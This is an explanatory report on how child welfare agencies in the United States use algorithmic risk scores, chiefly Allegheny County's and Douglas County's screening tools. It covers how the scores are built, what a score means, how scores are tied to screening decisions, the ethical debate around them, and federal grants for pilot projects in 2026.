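# Algorithmic risk scores and coercive action in child welfare

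## How a report of abuse or neglect can lead to a child's removal

Child welfare agencies, often called child protective services (CPS), are the public bodies that respond to reports that a parent or other caregiver has abused or neglected a child. In the United States, states or counties run them. They can take a child out of the home with a court's approval, or without it in an emergency. Over the past decade, some agencies have also given their staff a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as the child's entry into foster care within two years. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, often from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). How much action a score should prompt is disputed, and depends a good deal on which decision it informs, who makes that decision and what the law requires of them.

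The latest annual federal count, the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment*, came out on January 16, 2026 and covers fiscal year 2024. Agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports that year, according to a summary in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post critical of recent efforts to scale back intervention. They acted on 2,058,720 of those reports and concluded that 532,228 children were victims. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives a lower total of 4,087,496 reports, apparently because it makes no estimate for the few states that do not count the calls they turn away.

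There are less than a tenth as many removals as investigations. *The AFCARS Dashboard*, the Children's Bureau's federal foster care count, lists 175,008 children entering care in fiscal 2025, up from 172,600 the year before. These figures are preliminary, and the rise may be an artifact, since the count did not include Washington State's records until 2025.

### Screening

A report usually starts as a call to a hotline. People who meet children through their work, chiefly police, teachers and medical staff, made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies acted on in fiscal 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). State law obliges most of them to call. An intake worker writes down the allegation, and the agency then screens the report in, which means that it will respond, or screens it out. (Federal statistics call the allegation a "referral" until an agency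 has screened it in.)

At screening, staff ask whether the allegation, if true, would meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect, and whether they know enough to find the child. Nobody has to prove the allegation at this stage. Each state writes its own definition, but federal law sets a minimum, which covers a caretaker's recent act or failure to act that causes death, serious harm or sexual abuse, or that presents "an imminent risk of serious harm". No judge takes part in screening, and the family has no say.

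*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a field experiment in a Colorado county, describes how social workers screen reports. Three or four teams of about five meet every weekday morning to go through the reports that have arrived since the last meeting. One member looks up the family's past contact with the agency and any criminal justice record while another types notes into a shared document. The team decides on each report within minutes, using only the caller's account and the files. Teams in the study sent an investigator to about 30 percent of families. A few of the rest got a voluntary visit or an offer of services, but most heard nothing and often never learned that anyone had reported them.

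Thirty percent is low by national standards. Agencies across the country screened in 47.1 percent of reports in 2024, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Child Welfare Monitor attributes the fall largely to centralized hotlines, stricter criteria and a political mood that favors leaving families alone. Some agencies have put the screening questions into a form, such as Kentucky's Structured Decision Making tool, a checklist that turns the worker's answers into a recommended decision and response time. Unlike a predictive risk model, which takes its weights from past cases, the tool follows rules that people wrote. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* lists failure to link repeated reports among the common critiques of the screening process. A model running on linked records could plausibly fix this.

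### Investigation and finding

Once an agency has screened a report in, a caseworker goes to see the child. State policies often require a visit within 24 hours for the most urgent reports and allow several days for others. In fiscal 2023 the median of the states' average response times was 69 hours. The caseworker visits the home, talks to the child, the parents and the person who called, and checks records. In the Colorado county the investigator has 60 days to complete forms on the family's strengths and weaknesses and on the child's current and future risk of harm. In the 43 states with usable data, investigators and alternative-response workers averaged 66 completed cases each in fiscal 2023. As a result, few families get sustained attention.

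A caseworker can open an investigation without a court order. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, applies to CPS as it does to the police, so a caseworker can enter the home only with a court order, in an emergency or with the parents' consent, which parents usually give.

Some states send less serious reports to a gentler track called alternative response, in which a worker assesses what the family needs and makes no finding about maltreatment. An ordinary investigation ends with the caseworker and a supervisor deciding, again without a judge, whether the evidence supports the allegation. The usual standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) uses that standard to explain what a "substantiated" case is, but states have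 differed. New York recently raised its standard from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance. Texas now counts neglect only where a parent showed blatant disregard for the consequences and the child was harmed or put in immediate danger.

Of the children agencies investigated or assessed in 2024, 15.8 percent were victims by this measure, and 56.2 percent had unsubstantiated allegations. Most of the rest were either handled on the gentler track or included without an allegation of their own, typically because they lived with a child who had one. An unsubstantiated allegation may still be true. Infants cannot describe what happened, adults lie, and Child Welfare Monitor cites several studies in which a report predicted later reports almost as well as a confirmed finding did. Findings also vary by state. New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, a gap too large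 for any plausible difference in parenting to explain.

### Services, supervision and removal

The finding only loosely determines what the agency does next. It may close the case, offer services such as drug treatment or parenting help, or go to court. In 2024, CWLA reports, 583,698 children who were not victims received services after a response, about twice the 296,738 victims who did. Most of these services are legally voluntary, but parents know that the person offering them can also ask a judge to remove their child, and a refusal can count against them. Some agencies also persuade parents to send a child to live with a relative under a "safety plan". Josh Gupta-Kagan, a law professor at Columbia, has called this practice hidden foster care because no judge reviews it and it is generally not counted in removal figures.

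To compel a family, the agency files a petition in juvenile or family court. A judge hears evidence, usually weeks or months later, and decides whether the child is abused or neglected under state law. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence in most states and clear and convincing evidence in some. The judge may then leave the child at home under court-ordered supervision, with conditions for the parents, or place the child in foster care. Under federal funding rules, the first court order approving a removal must contain a finding that staying at home would be contrary to the child's welfare, and within 60 days of the removal the court must ordinarily find that the agency made reasonable efforts to avoid it. Ending parental rights requires clear and convincing evidence in every state, under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Santosky v. Kramer*.

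In an emergency removal, the child is taken before a judge rules. State laws give the power to do this to police officers, in many states to caseworkers as well, and in some to doctors. The officer or caseworker must have reasonable cause to believe that the child is in imminent danger and that there is no time to get a court order. They decide based on what they can see and hear, sometimes within the hour. A court hearing must follow, commonly within one to three working days. In Texas, a judge reviews the removal by the next working day, or within three days if no court is sitting. A full hearing, where the parents can contest the evidence, follows within 14 days.

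A minority of removals involve abuse in the everyday sense. Among children who entered care in fiscal 2025, the recorded circumstances included neglect for 55 percent, a caretaker's drug use for 29 percent, physical abuse for 13 percent and inadequate housing for 10 percent. A child can have more than one recorded circumstance. Some children are removed without a confirmed finding of abuse or neglect. In fiscal 2023, about 105,000 children with a confirmed finding and 40,000 without one entered foster care around the time of their investigations, though both counts include some children more than once. Among children who left care in fiscal 2025, 36 percent had been there for over two years and 4 percent left within eight days. Some of the shortest stays were presumably emergency removals that a judge or the agency soon reversed.

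In England, police officers can remove a child in an emergency without a court order, but social workers cannot. Section 46 of the Children Act 1989 lets an officer take a child to a safe place, or keep the child in one, such as a hospital, if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. Police protection lasts for at most 72 hours, and no hearing has to take place in that time, whereas most US states set a deadline for a hearing after an emergency removal. To keep the child for longer, the local council must persuade a court to make either an interim care order or an emergency protection order, which lasts up to eight days and which the court can extend once by up to seven.

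### Danger now and a forecast for two years

Anyone using the emergency power must decide whether the child is in danger today, what facts show it, and whether action can wait for a judge. A risk score is based on how often, among past families with similar records, a child entered care within two years. If a baby is alone in a flat with a caregiver who has passed out, the danger is extreme, but the score may be low because the family has no history of reports. A mother with six old reports who spent time in care as a child may have a high score on an afternoon when her children are fed and safe.

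New York's highest court defined imminent danger in *Nicholson v. Scoppetta* (2004), a case about children whom the city had taken from mothers who were victims of domestic violence. The court held that the danger must be near or impending, not merely possible. It also required judges to weigh the harm that removal itself does to a child.

The law does take future harm into account. An investigation is officially meant, in part, to find out whether a child is at risk of maltreatment, and England's test includes harm that is "likely". But in December 1995 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that for a care order likely harm means a real possibility that a court cannot sensibly ignore, and that the court must infer it from proved facts. Parents can dispute a fact by producing a doctor or a neighbor who saw something else, but it is much harder for them to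 dispute a statistical resemblance to other families. For the same reason, a forecast is better suited to early decisions than to late ones. A family's resemblance to others that later had serious trouble is a sensible reason to take a second look at a report, but it gives an officer at the door no evidence of what is happening inside.

### Two ways of being wrong

An investigation is coercive whatever the caseworker concludes. About 37 percent of American children go through a CPS investigation before they turn 18, according to an estimate that Grimon and Mills cite, and the share is higher for Black children. A caseworker may question a child at school before the parents know of the report, ask to see the child's skin for bruises, open the kitchen cupboards and telephone the family doctor. Parents who object are dealing with someone who can ask a court to remove their child. The record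 of the investigation can also affect how later reports are screened, since screening teams consult a family's past contact with the agency when a new call comes in.

A family may gain little when an agency makes no finding of abuse or neglect. In 2023, Texas's child welfare agency briefly took a couple's newborn daughter after they had a dispute with a pediatrician over her jaundice, and then concluded that it was "unable to determine" whether they had abused her. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the agency had violated the couple's right to due process because they had no way to appeal that conclusion, according to The Texas Tribune's *How a push to protect parental rights is reshaping Texas' foster care system* (2026).

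Leaving a child in an unsafe home can be fatal. States reported 1,773 deaths from abuse and neglect in 2024, down from 1,979, although Child Welfare Monitor attributes the whole decline to five states that changed how they counted deaths or counted them incorrectly. Neglect is often the cause. It accounted for 41 of the 59 deaths that Indiana attributed to caregivers in 2024, according to Indiana Public Media (2026). Grimon and Mills calculate that most California children whose maltreatment an agency first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that no one investigated. This is the strongest evidence that screening goes wrong, but some of those children may have been safe at the time of the earlier report, and a visit might have changed nothing. Visits don't always protect children either. In 2004 a nine-year-old boy in Arlington, Texas, starved to death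 after caseworkers had visited his home six times.

Suppose an agency receives reports on 100 families, and the event it wants to predict will occur in 10 of them within two years. The agency treats 20 families as high risk, including 6 of those 10. The other 14 are false positives, families treated as high risk in which the event would not occur. The 4 families it missed are false negatives. After a child's death makes the news, the agency becomes more cautious, lowers its cut-off for high risk, and treats 40 families as high risk. It now catches 9 of the 10, but it has 31 false positives. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so the agency needs a better prediction to reduce both.

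A false positive is different from an unsubstantiated report, which records what a caseworker could establish in a few weeks and is weak evidence about the next two years. When an agency misses a child in danger, the case may reach the newspapers and an official may lose their job, while families who went through a needless investigation mostly keep quiet about it.

Agencies use risk scores in this process mainly at screening, when staff have the least time and have not yet seen the child. In the Colorado county, the teams could consult the score only at that stage, and they still decided whether to investigate. Some agencies also run a model after an investigation opens and flag high-scoring cases for a supervisor to review more closely.

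## How a risk score is calculated and linked to action

The best-documented risk score in child welfare comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the county's hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive risk model, to help decide which reports to investigate. Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, led the team that developed it. Her research center also built the Douglas County Decision Aide for a suburban county south of Denver. (Grimon and Mills ran their experiment in a different Colorado county.) Douglas County introduced the tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomized trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

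The two tools calculate a risk score from a family's records in much the same way, but a high score leads to much more action in Allegheny than in Douglas County.

### The training records

To build a risk score, developers need records of past families whose later history the agency already knows. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how this was done for the version that Allegheny introduced in November 2018. The developers started with 82,211 records, one for each child on each report that the county received between April 2010 and July 2014. They tracked what happened to the children until July 2016, so every record had at least two years of follow-up. Then they dropped every report that staff had screened out, which left 45,801 records.

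They dropped those reports because the model forecasts what will happen to a child if the agency investigates. But the county applies it to every report, including the kinds its staff used to turn away, which are therefore scarce in the training data. The forecast is hard to check for those families because a child whom nobody visits rarely enters care. The two-year wait also makes any such model somewhat out of date. The weights that went live in late 2018 came from families reported more than four years earlier.

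Each Allegheny record had 451 candidate predictors. Most are counts or yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is under one, how many reports named the child in the past 90 days, how many months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether Medicaid paid for the birth. Race is not a predictor, but the county concedes in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that some predictors, such as criminal history, correlate with race.

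The quality of these records limits what the developers can use. The 2016 version used public benefit records and detailed mental health diagnoses, but agencies had changed how they recorded both since the training years, so the developers removed the benefit records and most of the mental health fields. In April 2017, about 10 percent of incoming reports got no score because the county held only basic facts about the families, such as age and address.

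*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Douglas County's model has 460 predictors, drawn from child welfare and public benefit records. Unlike Allegheny's model, it uses no criminal records. The developers trained it on data from the rest of the Denver area, excluding Douglas County, so it relies on the assumption that patterns from neighboring counties hold in Douglas, which is wealthier than most of them.

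### Whether the current allegation counts

The caller's allegation did not affect the score in Douglas County or in Allegheny County's 2016 model. Allegheny reasoned that a model is best at estimating long-term risk from old records, and that a screener can judge the current allegation without help. Leaving out the allegation can produce odd scores. One Douglas County caseworker, discussing a child who had been hurt in a fight with their mother, guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had had no history.

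Allegheny's screeners wanted the model to include the allegation, and the county agreed because doing so increased the screeners' confidence in the score. Since November 2018 the model has used the type of allegation as a predictor. The 2018 version has 14 yes-or-no categories, including neglect, truancy, physical maltreatment and a caregiver's substance abuse. The model still does not use the caller's account, so a bruise and a broken arm would presumably count the same.

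### What the models predict

Both tools estimate the chance that a child will enter out-of-home care within two years of the report. Agencies cannot reliably record serious abuse and neglect, so the tools use removal as a proxy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, although the model predicts removal. The county defends this choice of target by arguing that a judge orders removals after hearing lawyers for every side. Critics answer that the agency decides which families reach the judge.

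Allegheny's 2016 version had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. The developers dropped the second model in 2018, partly because a child caught in a custody dispute could score high just from repeated calls, and partly because Black children are more overrepresented in reports than at any later stage.

The developers also compared the removal score with records from Pittsburgh's children's hospital. Children on high-risk reports had 1.46 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury. As a placebo test, they looked at cancer, which a risk of abuse should not predict. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which was not statistically significant, but among non-Black children it was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. The developers concluded that the tool picks out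 only abuse-related injuries, but these figures make that less clear.

### From predictors to a probability

Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x's are the predictors, the b's are their weights, b₀ is a starting value, and p is the estimated chance of removal. The second line turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

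A hypothetical model might have two predictors and a starting value of −3. A foster care stay in the past year adds 1, and a parent's time in jail adds 0.5. A child with neither has a total of −3 and a probability of about 5 percent. With the parent's jail time alone, the probability is about 8 percent, and with both it is about 18 percent. The software calculates the weights that best fit what happened to past families, so nobody has to decide how much a jail stay should matter.

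With hundreds of predictors, many of them near-duplicates, software that simply looks for the best fit will give weight to coincidences in the training records. The developers therefore used the lasso, a form of regularized regression, which penalizes large weights. The software minimizes:

misfit to the training records + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₙ|)

A predictor gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Many weights shrink to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. Allegheny's 2018 model kept 126 of the 451 predictors. To set λ, the strength of the penalty, the developers split the training records into ten parts and repeatedly fitted the model on nine parts and tested it on the tenth.

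The developers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen child who entered care than to a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 50 percent. On records held back for testing, the lasso model reached 76 percent, compared with 64 percent for ordinary logistic regression. Two methods more complex than the lasso did no better, and the lasso was easier to run and debug. The developers first reported an AUC of about 77 percent for the 2016 model, but some children in the test data had siblings in the training data, which can inflate the AUC. The county's corrected figure is 70 percent.

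### From a probability to a score

Staff in Allegheny see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability. The developers ranked all the children by estimated probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 means that a child is in the top 5 percent. The model scores every child on a report, but the screener sees only the highest score.

Using the highest score among a household's children puts many more families at the top of the scale. The scale is designed so that 15 percent of children score from 18 to 20, but about 24 percent of reports met the county's high-risk rule, which requires a score in that range. This is probably because the average report names more than two children, and one child's score can put the whole household in that range. All else equal, a larger family is therefore more likely to get a high score.

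### What a score of 20 means

In Douglas County, a child with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance of entering out-of-home care within two years, and a child with a score below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance. Suppose the county scores 2,000 children, with 100 at each score from 1 to 20. About 35 of the 100 children who score 20 will enter care, and about 65 will not. Fewer than 40 of the 800 children who score below 9 will enter care.

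A child who scores 20 is therefore at least seven times as likely to be removed as a low-scoring child, but the score is still a poor predictor of removal for any one family. A county that assumed every child scoring 20 would enter care would be wrong nearly twice for every time it was right. A low score doesn't rule out removal either. Many more children have low scores, so that group could contain about as many future removals as the top band.

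The 65 children who stay home are false positives in the statistical sense, but their families may still have had serious problems. Some parents may have got help in time, and some harm goes undetected.

The score ranks a child within one population, so scores cannot be compared between counties, and a 20 does not mean twice the risk of a 10. In Allegheny's test data, around 55 percent of children with a 20 entered care within two years. Douglas County's screen shows the placement rate next to the score, but Eiermann and colleagues found that caseworkers discussed only the score.

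### Points-based checklists

Most agencies that score risk use a form. About two-thirds of states use a version of Structured Decision Making, the family of checklists that includes Kentucky's hotline tool, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). In its risk assessment, the caseworker answers a short list of questions, each answer carries points, and the total puts the family in a category such as "very high" risk. The total is also a weighted sum, but it uses far fewer predictors, and a person has to supply the answers.

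Allegheny County, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, says that checklists have to be short, that some of their questions call for subjective judgment, that workers make mistakes filling them out, and that hardly anyone has tested them on local families. It cites a California study that compared the 7 percent of children whom a predictive model ranked highest with an equally large group whom the checklist rated very high risk. In the model's group, 74.9 percent entered foster care, against 50.3 percent in the checklist's group. The gap is large, but the researchers modeled their tool on Allegheny's, so they may have built it to predict placement.

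A parent's lawyer can check a score from a one-page checklist by finding any wrong answer and adding up the points again, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. Allegheny publishes its list of predictors and provides the weights on request, but to check a score the lawyer would need the values of 126 variables for each child in the household.

### Ways to tie a score to action

An agency must decide which action, if any, a predicted 35 percent chance of removal should trigger. Some triggers make it harder than others for staff to choose a different action.

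The weakest way to link a score to action is to show the score as information. In Douglas County, a team of caseworkers forms a first view of the report before opening the score, then weighs the score in its final decision. No score requires any particular action, and the tool's rules don't require a team to explain why it ignored a score of 20.

An agency can also use scores to prioritize cases, giving high-scoring families a faster response or a more experienced investigator. This can matter a great deal when staff are short. In late 2017, Allegheny's screeners were overwhelmed with calls and began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. In 2019, the county considered letting a manager use the score to set response times and staffing for investigations.

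A stronger response to a high score is a mandatory second review by a supervisor or specialist, which is roughly how New York City's model works. The reviewer can agree with the original decision, but has to spend time on the family and is likely to find more the longer they look.

Under a default with override, the score determines the decision unless a person acts to change it. Allegheny uses defaults at both ends of its scale. A supervisor who overrides the default leaves a record that others can read if the child later comes to harm.

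The strongest trigger is a mandatory rule, which leaves staff no choice. Neither county has such a rule for its scores, but Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it.

This ranking covers only how strictly staff must follow the score. The amount of coercion also depends on how many families score above the threshold and what happens to them next. A mandatory rule that sends a family an offer of childcare is less coercive than a score shown "for information" to an official deciding whether to remove a child.

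### Allegheny's high-risk and low-risk protocols

In Allegheny the score can affect only reports that Pennsylvania classifies as general protective services. These reports mostly allege neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and made up about 82 percent of the county's reports in 2019–2021. The county has to investigate all other reports anyway.

When one of these reports comes in, the screener questions the caller, checks the names against the county's data, adds anyone else in the household and reviews the family's past contact with county services. The screener must run the tool before anyone can finalize a decision. In most cases the screen shows a number on a scale from green to red, labeled "low" for 1 to 9, "medium" for 10 to 14 and "high" for 15 to 20. No rule ties these scores to a particular decision. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides.

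If the report meets the conditions for one of two protocols, the screen shows the name of the protocol and no number. A screener can't tell whether a "high-risk protocol" family scored 18 or 20. The conditions have changed over time:

| In force from | Default is to investigate | Default is to screen out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Highest score is 18 or more | No such rule |
| November 29, 2018 | Highest score is 18 or more, and at least one child is 16 or younger | Highest score is 10 or less, and every child is 12 or older |
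| October 26, 2019 | No change | Highest score is 12 or less, and every child is 7 or older |

The county called the 2016 rule a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors could override it and did so in more than a third of cases. The county chose the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. The 2018 version replaced the label with "high-risk protocol". To screen out a report under this protocol, a supervisor has to override the default and justify the decision in writing.

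The county has described the age condition both as "16 or younger" and as "younger than 16", so it is unclear whether a household whose youngest child is 16 meets it. Any child on the report can satisfy the condition, including one with a low score. A 17-year-old who scores 19 will put the household under the high-risk protocol if a four-year-old sibling who scores 5 is also on the report. If the 17-year-old is the only child on the report, the screener sees the 19 and has full discretion.

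The low-risk protocol recommends screening reports out, so its errors are false negatives. The county describes screening in a low-risk report as a supervisor's override, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool, write in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that doing so needs no supervisor approval. The difference may not matter much in practice, since a supervisor reviews the screener's recommendation either way.

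The 2019 change considerably widened the low-risk protocol. Before the change, a screener handling a report on a nine-year-old with a score of 12 would have seen the number and the label "medium" and made a judgment. Afterwards, the default was to screen the report out. Under the 2018 rule, the low-risk protocol had covered about 4 percent of reports. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) classed 8.7 percent of the children in general protective reports as low-risk protocol during roughly the first year of the wider rule.

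In the developers' test data, the 2018 high-risk rule would have flagged 238 out of 1,000 investigated reports. In about 113 of those, a child entered care within two years. The other 125, slightly more than half, were false positives. (Elsewhere in the same document, the developers give a somewhat lower success rate.) The rule would have missed another 98 reports that led to a removal, so it would have caught a little over half of the removals. The low-risk rule would have covered 41 reports, of which about 3 led to a removal.

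Allegheny has so far kept the score out of removal decisions. Investigators, caseworkers and the courts do not see it. In 2019 the county considered showing the score to investigation supervisors, or using it to pick cases for quality review, because it thought too many high-risk families were still getting no services. As of April 2024, the county still used the score only for screening.

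## The case for giving scores to the staff who screen reports

The case for risk scores starts with the problems staff had screening reports without them. Allegheny County had a linked database, rare in American child welfare, in which screeners could look up child protection, mental health, drug treatment and homelessness records for everyone on a report. In a 2017 paper, the first document in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), the developers of the risk score argued that the county was making poor use of this information. Screeners struggled to get through all the records on every adult and child, and the county had no way to make them weigh the records consistently. A father's recent time in jail might lead staff to investigate one report and go unnoticed in another. Allegheny's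 staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day and had no assessment tool before 2016, the department wrote in 2024.

Software can go through every record and give each fact the same weight each time. Vaithianathan developed this argument with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who was at the University of Southern California when they built the Allegheny tool. They accept that the model makes many mistakes, but they think people make more without it. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018), which they wrote with Chouldechova and others, calls human judgments "biased and imperfect" but concedes that relying on government records could disadvantage poor communities. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, was blunter in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (2025):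 "the gut isn't just that good at this".

The county wanted the tool to identify more children in danger, spare families investigations that were unlikely to find anything, and make screeners more consistent. Supporters therefore deny that its purpose is to investigate more people. The developers wrote that, all else being equal, society should want as few investigations as possible because they can harm families.

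### How much better than a person?

The county argues that staff made poor decisions before the tool, screening in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screening out one in four of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels come from the model's own scores, which the developers calculated afterwards for old reports, so the figures show only that the staff and the model disagreed. To show that the staff were wrong, the county would need to know what happened to the high-scoring children whom nobody investigated. Screeners may have had good reasons for screening out some of those reports, such as a trivial allegation. The share of low-risk reports screened in also depends on how low risk is defined. The developers' 2017 paper reported 24 percent, about half the county's later number, probably because a report then had to score low on both of the original models to count as low risk.

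The developers also compared the model with simple rules, which gives better evidence because it uses what later happened to the children. A busy screener might reasonably worry about any report in which someone had been the subject of at least two other reports in the past year. That rule picks out 21 percent of reports, and 15 percent of the children on them entered care within two years. Among the same number of reports ranked highest by the model, 27 percent of the children did. But a real screener also hears the allegation, so this comparison doesn't show that the model would do better than a screener.

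The evidence is weakest on deaths and critical injuries. The developers found 21 children who were killed or critically injured by maltreatment more than 50 days after someone had reported their family. Staff had investigated 11 of these reports and screened out 10. The developers could score 18 of the reports, and only half of those scored 15 or more. The model therefore doesn't look clearly better than the staff, and 21 cases are too few to settle which is better.

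### Dare and Gambrill's ethical review

Before the launch, the county asked two academics, Eileen Gambrill (University of California, Berkeley) and Tim Dare (University of Auckland), to review the tool's ethics. Their review, *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill 2017), gives the fullest version of the argument from comparison. Screeners were already deciding which families to investigate and would continue without the tool. Dare and Gambrill therefore argued that any ethical question about it was "essentially and unavoidably comparative", and that its drawbacks had to be weighed against those of plausible alternatives.

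They held that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists or even very good professionals. They also considered models more transparent, since an agency can measure a model's error rate and plan for it. They concluded that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". The developers had not offered enough support for the claim about very good professionals, since they had directly compared their models only with a checklist and simple rules.

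The county called Dare and Gambrill an independent team, but the developers' paper lists both in the research consortium that won the county's contract in 2014, so they were reviewing their partners' work. Their argument could still be right, but this connection is a reason to check its premises.

Consent was a harder problem for them, because many families have no real choice about giving the government their data. They answered that the county would score a family only after a call to the hotline, which gives it at least some reason to look. Scoring every child at birth, which the project team had decided against, would have lacked that justification. They also assumed that a diligent screener could already have found the same information.

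They accepted that racially biased records could lead the model to overstate a family's risk. They compared this with predictive policing, where past stops of young Black men lead to more stops. But they argued that child welfare is different because a high score leads to a home visit, where a professional can find out whether the child is really at risk and offer help. This argument treats an investigation mainly as a way to learn about a family and help it, though parents may well see it differently.

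Their approval was conditional. The county replied in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

| Dare and Gambrill's condition | The county's response |
|---|---|
| Train staff to expect false positives and to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes | Three hours of training before the launch, with discussion of real cases |
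| Show scores only to trained staff who need them | Agreed |
| Let experienced professionals judge how to respond to a high score | A policy that the score should "never override the workers' clinical judgment" |
| Make the response supportive and as unintrusive as possible | Agreed that the aim is to protect and not to punish |
| Follow the score with services that work | Said that its immediate concern was choosing the right children to investigate |
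| Monitor the tool continuously | Two outside evaluations, weekly reports and a review of the model within a year |
| Fund the system properly, and don't use the tool as an excuse for cuts | No commitment |

Some of these answers are weaker than they look. For example, the policy on clinical judgment took effect alongside the "mandatory screen-in" rule, which only a supervisor could override.

The requirement about services comes from the World Health Organization's principles for medical screening, one of which is that the condition should have a treatment. Dare and Gambrill asked what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nothing effective follows. The county replied that the intervention was the investigation itself, and that only an investigation could identify the families who most needed services. That is true, but it doesn't show that the services work.

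The county also left out the comparison with plausible alternatives that Dare and Gambrill had asked for, and compared the tool only with the status quo. One alternative, a short visit known as a field screen, was already in use. Staff had to make one before screening out any report about a child under seven, and the developers had found signs that these visits reduced racial disparities in screening. When the county launched the tool, it lowered the age for compulsory visits to three and under, added a few other triggers, such as a fourth report in two years with no investigation, and let staff make more visits at their own discretion.

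### The federal push

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that includes the Children's Bureau, has taken up the developers' argument and extended it beyond screening. In December 2025 it invited state and local agencies to discuss predictive models. Of the 21 that sent representatives, StateScoop reported, only those from four states had counties that used one. ACF then set out its position in the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief dated March 5, 2026. (ACF's later press release puts both the meeting and the brief a year earlier, evidently by mistake.)

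ACF mainly compares predictive models with checklists, which it says are used by most agencies and have "minimal predictive accuracy". It describes the models as more accurate, more consistent and much less work for staff, and says that trials and other studies point to safer children and smaller disparities. Allegheny had no checklist when it adopted its tool, but an agency that already uses one needs to know whether a model would improve on it.

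On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for pilots through its *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). State, territorial and tribal agencies could apply for up to $600,000 each over three years. ACF said it was particularly interested in models that help staff make consistent and accurate decisions at hotline intake, and in "systems to flag high-risk cases during investigations". It also invited agencies to use risk scores to run quality checks, balance caseloads, find children eligible for federally funded services that prevent foster care, and recruit foster families and match them with children.

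Each applicant had to explain how it would set and evaluate its risk thresholds, whether they suited the jurisdiction, what "opportunities for clinical overrides" staff would have, and how it would recalibrate the model over time. ACF did not set a threshold, specify who should be able to override a score, or rule out any action that a flag might trigger. Reviewers could award 10 points for an applicant's plan to evaluate the project, the same as the bonus for joining A Home for Every Child, ACF's campaign to have a foster home available for every child who needs one. ACF also barred grantees from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear whether that covers an audit of racial disparities, which the Allegheny developers recommended.

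The campaign also shaped how the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) described the purpose of the tools. The agency's 2026 press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, said that identifying low-risk families would prevent unnecessary entries into foster care and that flagging high-risk cases would "ensure children who truly need placement receive it quickly". Allegheny's developers made no such promise, and the county trained its screeners not to pass the score on to investigators. Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who studies these models, told StateScoop that a high score prompts staff to pay attention to a family and is not an instruction to remove the child.

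In August 2026, ACF chose ten grant recipients from 21 applications. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Alex Adams, the ACF assistant secretary, said in StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* that all the projects were for "decision support, not decision making". Some projects will sort hotline calls, while others will deal with foster placements or paperwork. The grants are small, but Adams pointed out that any state can already get federal money for half of certain costs of building a model.

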